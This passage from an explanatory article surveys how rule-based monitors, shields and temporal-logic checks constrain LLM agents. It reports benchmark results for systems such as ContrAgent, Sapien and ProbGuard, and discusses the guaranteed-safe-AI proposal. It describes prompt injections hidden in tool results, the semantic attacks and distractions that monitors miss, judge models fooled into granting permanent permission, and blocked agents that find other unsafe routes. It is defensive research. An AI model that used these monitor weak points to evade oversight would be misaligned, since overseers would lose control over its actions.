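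ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, where its contracts detected about 75% of the unsafe runs. They detected only 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to gaps in what the contracts cover, not to errors in the propositions, but do not explain why these gaps barely affected the live result. The contracts falsely flagged less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

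ContrAgent also re-examined recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that normally scores only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it did not complete any task four times without breaking a rule.

That zero comes mostly from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without this rule, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rises to 59% for retail, 26% for airlines and 19% for telecoms, compared with original scores of 60%, 36% and 25%. Other models broke rules with more obvious consequences. In telecoms, for instance, OpenAI's o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

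On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 71.8% of the tasks, compared with 72.6% without ContrAgent. However, the contracts' list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would not have for a new request. A second version reduced successful attacks to 0.79%, but the researchers tested it on the same attacks from which it had learned its contracts.

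Two of ContrAgent's three authors work for Sponsio Labs, which develops such checks, and the system grew out of the company's open-source software. Their commercial interest in the results makes replication by others more important.

MENTOR's scores are stricter than single-run averages because a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all five runs. The table shows results on MANTRA, a benchmark by the same researchers, with MENTOR giving its advice as text.

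| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, without and with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% / 77% | 64% / 72% |
| Treating patients | 49% / 63% | 58% / 72% |
| Retail | 21% / 40% | 23% / 26% |
| Airline | 34% / 61% | 55% / 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The improvement was largest for small open-weight models. On the bank tasks from SOPBench, which Anand and colleagues call AgentOrca, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 76% and Qwen3-8B from 37% to 80%. On MANTRA, the token shield helped Llama more than text advice did, but on the bank tasks Llama reached only 43% with the shield.

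MENTOR enforces its formulas as strictly as Agent-C does, yet its scores are far from 100%. The benchmarks use their own checkers instead of MENTOR's formulas, and the agent also has to complete the task. The score can therefore fall because of a mistranslated rule, a wrong label or an agent that runs out of calls, so it is better evidence of how the whole system performs.

Even an independent checker can miss violations. Anand and colleagues excluded a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, from their main results because its scorer ignored the arguments of tool calls. In one SOP-Bench domain, agents had to look up a patient's insurance status and other details and then register the patient with the results. When Qwen3 ran without a shield, 68% of the runs that the scorer counted as successful contained a registration that did not match the lookups.

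The models in all these tests are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may break fewer rules on their own, so a check may prevent fewer violations than these figures suggest. They may also respond better to advice after a check blocks a call, as the stronger models in MENTOR's tests did.

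## Language model behaviour that finite propositions do not capture

A program can reliably check a tool call because the call has a name and arguments in a fixed format. Much of what a language model agent does has no such format. For example, the agent chooses how to word a message, which facts to leave out, and which web page to rely on. A temporal formula cannot refer to any of this unless somebody supplies a proposition for it. A richer logic or a better log solves some of these problems. Others remain because nobody knows how to compute the missing proposition, or how likely each next event is.

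### Names, amounts and times

Suppose an agent may pay only people whose bank details it has looked up. With ten possible payees, an automaton that checks this rule needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which of them the agent has looked up. If the number of payees is unlimited, no finite automaton is large enough, because at least two different sets of payees will lead to the same state. The automaton will then give the same verdict for both sets on a payment to someone who is in only one of them, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

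First-order temporal logic solves this by letting formulas refer to values. The rule becomes

G ∀p (pay(p) → once looked_up(p)),

where p stands for any payee and "once" means "now or at some earlier step". A monitor for this formula keeps a growing list of names instead of a fixed set of states. Some versions of the logic also have time limits. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used an existing monitor called MonPoly to check a rule that an agent may export data only if the user consented less than 24 hours earlier. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and reported the same export after 48 hours as a violation.

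Numbers, such as the refund amount in ContrAgent, can also stay outside the automaton. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea for learned robots. In its logic, a basic statement can be an arithmetic formula, such as "the robot is within distance r of the shelf, the object's ID is H123 and its weight is below 10". A solver computes whether the statement is true at each step, so the designer need not write a separate labelling program for every new task. If each statement concerns a single step, a program can replace each one with an ordinary proposition and build the usual DFA.

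The full version of this logic can also compare a value with its value at the next step, as in "the balance never falls". Such formulas can describe the step-by-step run of any computer program, so the logic is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some trace satisfies it. Checking a recorded trace remains easy because all the numbers are known. But the designer can no longer rely on a program to determine in advance whether two rules conflict, or whether an agent can still fulfil an open duty.

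### Even numbers and secrets

LTL cannot count in cycles, so no LTL formula can express that an agent has pressed a switch an even number of times. This matters if each press toggles an alarm. A designer can easily work around this by writing the two-state automaton by hand or by adding a proposition *alarm_on* that the software updates after every press.

A formula about single runs cannot express a rule such as "the customer's nationality makes no difference to the refund decision". Suppose that the nationality and the decision can each only be 0 or 1. An agent that always decides 0 obeys the rule, and so does an agent that always decides 1. Together, these two agents can produce all four combinations of nationality and decision, so a formula that accepts everything both agents do must accept all four. It then also accepts an agent that decides 0 for one nationality and 1 for the other,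 even though that agent breaks the rule.

Computer scientists call rules that compare several runs *hyperproperties*. One example is the rule that a customer's nationality must not affect whether the agent approves a request. A run-time monitor cannot check this rule because it observes only the run that happens, but a tester can run the agent on two requests that differ only in nationality. Since a language model's output is partly random, one pair of runs is weak evidence. The tester needs about 1,600 runs for each nationality to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 55% with a standard statistical test.

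### A rule against misleading the user

Suppose a customer-service agent must not mislead the user. In LTL this is G ¬misleading, and its automaton has two states. The formula is simple because it leaves all the difficulty to grounding, where some component has to decide whether *misleading* is true of each message.

The message "Your refund is on its way" is accurate if the agent has issued the refund, and false if the refund is still waiting for an approval that may never come. If the customer returned two items and the agent refunded only one, the message is true, but the customer will probably expect the money for both. The correct label depends on what has happened and on the customer's existing beliefs, which no log contains.

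A designer can replace *misleading* with propositions that a program can check, such as "every price in the message matches the database". These propositions are useful, but each covers only one way of misleading someone, and a language model can mislead with wording that none of them covers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal definition of harm would need a very detailed world model. A specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People would still disagree about borderline cases of harm.

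In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed on the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others achieved their aim through the agent's written reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but all the call's arguments were legitimate values, so it broke none of the rules. If a rule required the agent to finish its task, the distractions would at least count as failures. Catching the attacks that work through written replies requires evaluating the text.

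Xiao and colleagues also applied ContrAgent to R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent conversations, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe conversations, and 97% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues report that the unsafe conversations it missed were unsafe because of their meaning rather than the agent's procedure.

### Propositions judged by a model

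A second language model can judge whether a proposition is true when no ordinary program can. *Sapien*, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed at Google, makes limited use of such judgements. For each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls.

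If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of notes.md, for example, the policy lets the agent read that file and then send one email to Alice's address. No ordinary program can determine whether the email summarizes the file faithfully, so the policy passes both to a language model with a yes-or-no question.

In LTL, the condition on the email would be G (send → (to_alice ∧ faithful)). If a sentence in the file misleads the judge into answering "yes" for faithful, the summary may be wrong, but it still goes only to Alice. A judged proposition joined to other conditions by "and" can only narrow what those conditions permit.

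The same judge's errors can do more damage elsewhere in a formula. Under (¬pay U approved) ∨ G ¬pay, a model might read the manager's emails to decide whether *approved* is true. A single wrong "yes" permanently satisfies the formula, so the monitor permits every payment from then on.

A judge that wrongly answers "no" can block a legitimate task. In one test, a judge rejected a change to the user's rent payment because the payment was described as a "standing order" in the request but listed as a one-time payment in the bank's data. Such failures were uncommon. Depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with *Sapien* than without any policy.

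To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and that every judge always answers "yes". They then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, *Sapien* ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 combinations of task and attack. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, it ruled out 62.5% to 85%, depending on the model.

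The researchers classified 82.1% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 84% of those on Toolathlon as semantic. Usually the harm lay in the content of a file, message or reply that the agent was allowed to write. The researchers assumed that every judge had been fooled, so the test does not measure how many of these attacks a real judge would catch.

### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a model labels one message per step and has a 2% chance of mislabelling it, independently at each step. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reducing this to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

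Real errors are seldom independent. If a model consistently misreads one manager's emails, its errors cluster in the runs that involve that manager. In the extreme case, 2% of runs have every label wrong and the other 98% have no errors.

How much an error matters depends on the formula. If a run contains 50 emails without an approval, and the model mistakes each for an approval with probability 2%, the office agent receives false permission in 64% of runs. If the rule is "never send a misleading message" and one of the agent's 50 messages is misleading, the model misses it with probability only 2%. However, if the model also misjudges 2% of harmless messages, it blocks at least one of the other 49 in 63% of runs. A designer should therefore take propositions that grant permanent permission, such as *approved*, from a reliable source like a button or a tool result.

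Grounding can be almost perfect for facts that a program can read directly from a tool call. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues replaced ContrAgent's value for its most influential proposition, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, with the true value. The share of unsafe runs that ContrAgent detected rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%.

Sorting tools into categories is already less reliable. Kekatos and colleagues used a program that classified tools by keywords in their names, and it got 47 of 54 entirely right. An early version looked for the letters "ack", as in "acknowledge", to recognise approvals, but this also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After the researchers corrected this and a similar mistake, their rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, up from 61.6%.

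### Degrees of belief

A true-or-false label also hides how strong the evidence for it was. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each label with an *opinion*, which consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r observations for a proposition and s against it, the usual values are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

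If a car's camera has reported an obstacle once, the belief that there is an obstacle is 0.33, the disbelief is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.67. After 65 reports for an obstacle and 32 against it, the belief is 0.66, the disbelief 0.32 and the uncertainty 0.02. With a prior probability of 1/2, the estimated probability of an obstacle is 2/3 in both cases. A monitor that uses only this probability cannot distinguish the two cases, although more observations would help much more in the first.

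A program evaluates "always safe" or "eventually an obstacle" by combining the opinions from successive steps. The user chooses how to combine them and how much belief is enough for a verdict. In one test, belief that the situation was safe dropped briefly during an 80-step trace, as it might after a camera error, and then recovered. With a belief threshold of 0.8, "always safe" was judged satisfied under two ways of combining the opinions and violated under a third.

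Herd and colleagues see this as useful flexibility, since some applications should tolerate a brief error and others should not. But two teams can apply the same formula to the same data and reach opposite verdicts, so the formula alone no longer determines what the agent must do. The researchers tested the method only on artificial traces. The published version also leaves out the "until" operator, so it cannot express "no payment before approval".

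Opinions do not make it easier to decide what is misleading. If a language model assigns high confidence to the judgement that a misleading message is honest, the monitor receives strong belief in the wrong answer.

### Approvals and timestamps that nobody recorded

Even a clear proposition is useless if the log does not record the event. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded agent runs. Each rule requires approval before a certain kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The runs came from AgentDojo, R-Judge and STAC. STAC is a set of 483 attacks that chain together tool calls that look harmless individually.

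| Recorded runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all settings | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | – |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o and count only attacks that succeeded. A rule that flags 29.3% of harmless runs could select cases for human review, but using it to block actions automatically would interrupt too many legitimate tasks.

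The rules performed this way because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The user writes one message at the start and never gets another turn, so there is no opportunity to approve anything later. "No payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, and a list of forbidden words in tool names would give the same result. In banking, the attackers want a payment made, and the user has usually asked for one too. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks.

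Better benchmarks could solve this problem. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks with the agent throughout the task, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. The three attack datasets have no timestamps, so rules with time limits, such as the one about consent, had to be tested on examples written for the purpose.

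Rules improve when the log contains the relevant details. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee did not appear in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule flagged fewer harmless runs (24% instead of 44%) but also fewer successful attacks (70% instead of 79.2%). This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in the data, the new rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the old one had flagged. Such rules depend on the record of where a value came from, which can be falsified.

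Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low R-Judge figure of 23.6% to the many conversations that are unsafe only because of their content, and expect other rule-based checks to do no better. But ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe conversations in the same collection. Xiao and colleagues derived its contracts from the benchmark's own list of risk types, which may have helped a great deal. The difference shows that five general rules are a poor measure of what rule-based checks can achieve.

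### Probabilities that nobody knows

The planning methods for robots also need a model of what happens next. A language model's next action can depend on all the text it has received, so each state would have to include that text. Language models process text as tokens, which are word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens. This number is finite but far too large for the states to be listed, and most of them would never occur twice.

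The environment is a bigger obstacle. The company that runs a model can compute the probability of each next token, but nobody knows how likely a customer is to change their mind or what a web page will contain tomorrow. Using intervals instead of exact probabilities does not help with events that nobody thought to include.

Without transition probabilities, a check can still enforce "no payment before approval", because the agent can always obey this rule by waiting. But a planner cannot compute how likely the agent is to finish its task, or which fallback has the highest expected progression after a refusal.

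A monitoring program can only estimate the probability of an agent's next state, for example from past runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and two colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of basic statements chosen by a designer, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values for these statements is a state. The program then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In one model of a household agent, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these cases. The estimated probability of this transition is 31/184, or 16.8%.

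The result is a Markov chain, from which PRISM computes the probability that the agent stays safe from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, *ProbGuard* can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. In one example, the estimated probability of staying safe was 0.86 and the threshold was 0.9, so the agent received a warning that it was about to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

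In household tests, *ProbGuard*'s warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without them. Stopping the agent at a strict threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. *ProbGuard* also predicted every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios. At the most permissive threshold, the average time between warning and violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios, and the shortest is too short to be useful.

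Wang and Wei's bound on the error of the estimated probability holds only if every state is visited enough times. In the driving models, small errors in the transition probabilities can grow by a factor of 10⁷ or more, and the required number of visits rises with the square of this factor. A tolerance of 0.1 would require more than 10¹⁴ visits to each state. For driving, the researchers therefore used a weaker bound that covers only the property they monitor. They collected 30 runs per scenario, which they acknowledge is far too few for a formal guarantee. An event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

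The bound also assumes that the chosen statements include everything that affects the next step. If they record that the agent is out of the kitchen but not for how long, the model treats a one-minute absence the same as a nine-minute one. Future runs must resemble the recorded ones, so a new language model or prompt may require new data.

A Markov chain contains no choices of action, so a planner cannot use it to find the best fallback. If the recorded runs contained no warnings, the chain also does not predict how the agent will react to one.

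How agents react to a blocked action can be important. Dantas and colleagues discuss a τ-bench study in which a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Agent-C and MENTOR raised the share of tasks completed in their own tests.

### The case for guaranteed safety

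Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI systems should nevertheless aim for mathematical guarantees. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves either that the system meets the specification in the world model or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some bound. Robot planning is a small example, with an MDP as the world model, a temporal-logic formula as the specification and a model checker as the verifier.

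The paper's main argument is that testing is not enough. Testers can overlook serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also apply only if later use resembles the tests, and a powerful AI system may change the conditions in which it operates. Developers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to meet much stricter safety standards, and according to the paper, the standards for equally dangerous AI systems should be no lower.

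Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as "no refund before approval", are at level 3. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine whether some of its propositions are true. This would allow a rule against misleading messages. A proof would then show that the network never labels a message as misleading, but some messages could still mislead people.

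Current systems for language model agents are far from this goal. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that is sound and complete, works at scale, captures the meaning of the rules and keeps the agent useful. Better automated theorem proving would improve the verifier, but not the world model or the specification.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, which is Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.99 if ε is 0.00001, but only 0.37 if ε is 0.001. However, the value of ε needs justification. For the behaviour of customers or markets, the evidence would have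 to come from past observations, which again assumes that the future will resemble the past.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a system may act effectively without containing a model that people can extract and inspect. Doing harm also takes only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

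Their strongest reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Experts can then dispute a particular assumption, and a program can check for signs that it has failed. Even if the resulting guarantee is weak, this is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a set of possible human actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them, much as the shield for the water tank allows for every possible inflow. If the set contains every possible reaction to a message, hardly any agent that writes messages can be proved safe, because someone might react dangerously to almost anything. If the set is smaller,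 the guarantee fails when someone acts outside it. A proof is therefore most realistic where people have only a few possible responses, such as pressing one button to approve a payment or another to refuse it.
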